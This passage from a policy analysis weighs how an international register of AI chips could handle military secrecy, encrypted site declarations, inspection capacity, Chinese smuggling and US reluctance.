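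Governments have a similar worry about military data centres. Keeping a large building off the register would hide little, since other countries can see it from above. But they often can't tell which data centres serve the armed forces. A register entry could omit that and still list who owns the chips.

The running balance creates a harder problem, because subtracting the chips held by civilian owners from the chips a country received reveals roughly how many its military has. A government could instead declare a single total for chips withdrawn for military use, without saying where they are. Powerful states probably wouldn't join without this option, but a dishonest government could use it to hide any number of chips. Requiring a minister to sign each withdrawal, and reporting the total to the other members, would at least make a sudden increase visible.

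Sharing only aggregated data, as one of the 2025 proposals suggests, protects more secrets but gives inspectors nothing to check. A better compromise might be for each government to deposit an encrypted list of its civilian sites and chips. Inspectors would pick a few entries at random, and the government would reveal only those. Rivals would learn little, and the government couldn't change the list after the inspectors chose their entries.

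### Running a register internationally

A small UN office like UNOOSA could host the register cheaply, but UNOOSA can't question what governments tell it, and governments would have more to hide about chips than about most satellites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a new body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Such a body would be more useful but much harder to agree on. The chip-making countries could also start a register among themselves. Only about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, so a register without China could cover up to 90% of that added power.

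The record-keeping would have to be automatic. Suppose makers sell 5 million chips a year and each changes hands three times on its way to a data centre, making 15 million changes of ownership. If buyers' and sellers' reports disagree about 1% of them, staff would have 150,000 discrepancies to resolve, or 1,500 if each concerns a shipment of 100 chips. A few dozen investigators could handle 1,500 queries, but they could not edit and translate 15 million entries. The UN took months to publish satellite filings because its staff had to edit and translate them. A common format for serial numbers would therefore matter more than a large staff.

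*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a 1-megawatt threshold would cover thousands or tens of thousands of data centres. At the OPCW's planned pace of 200 industry inspections a year, visiting 10,000 data centres once would take 50 years, while visiting only the 400 largest would take two. Inspectors should concentrate on the largest sites but also visit a random sample of the rest, so that owners of smaller sites can't be sure of avoiding inspection.

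Rival states may well refuse to let the inspectors in. The best evidence that they might agree is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States, Russia and China all accept inspections of their chemical plants. But they accepted those inspections as part of a complete ban on chemical weapons, and none of them has agreed to give up AI. Chips also have so many uses that an inspector who finds 50,000 of them where the registry lists them learns little about whether the owner is doing anything dangerous.

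China would have particular reasons to refuse. Smuggled chips make up about a third of its computing power on Epoch AI's central estimate, and an honest opening declaration would have to include them. Chinese companies would be unlikely to declare chips that the US might then demand back or use as evidence against their suppliers. The register would probably have to accept opening declarations that don't explain how the chips arrived. American lawmakers would find this hard to support while they are trying to stop the smuggling.

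The United States might be just as reluctant. It has most of the world's AI chips, so it would face most of the inspections, and its companies would worry about foreign inspectors learning how they build their data centres.

Governments are therefore much more likely to track the chips they export, and perhaps to exchange national totals, than to accept inspections any time soon. Inspections would require a bargain that benefits each side. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the IAEA helps enforce, offers its members access to civilian nuclear technology. The equivalent for AI would be to let China buy better chips if it allowed inspections of where they go. Congress is moving in the opposite direction, and one of the bills attached to the defence package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Such a ban could still be useful in negotiations if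 the US were willing to lift it.
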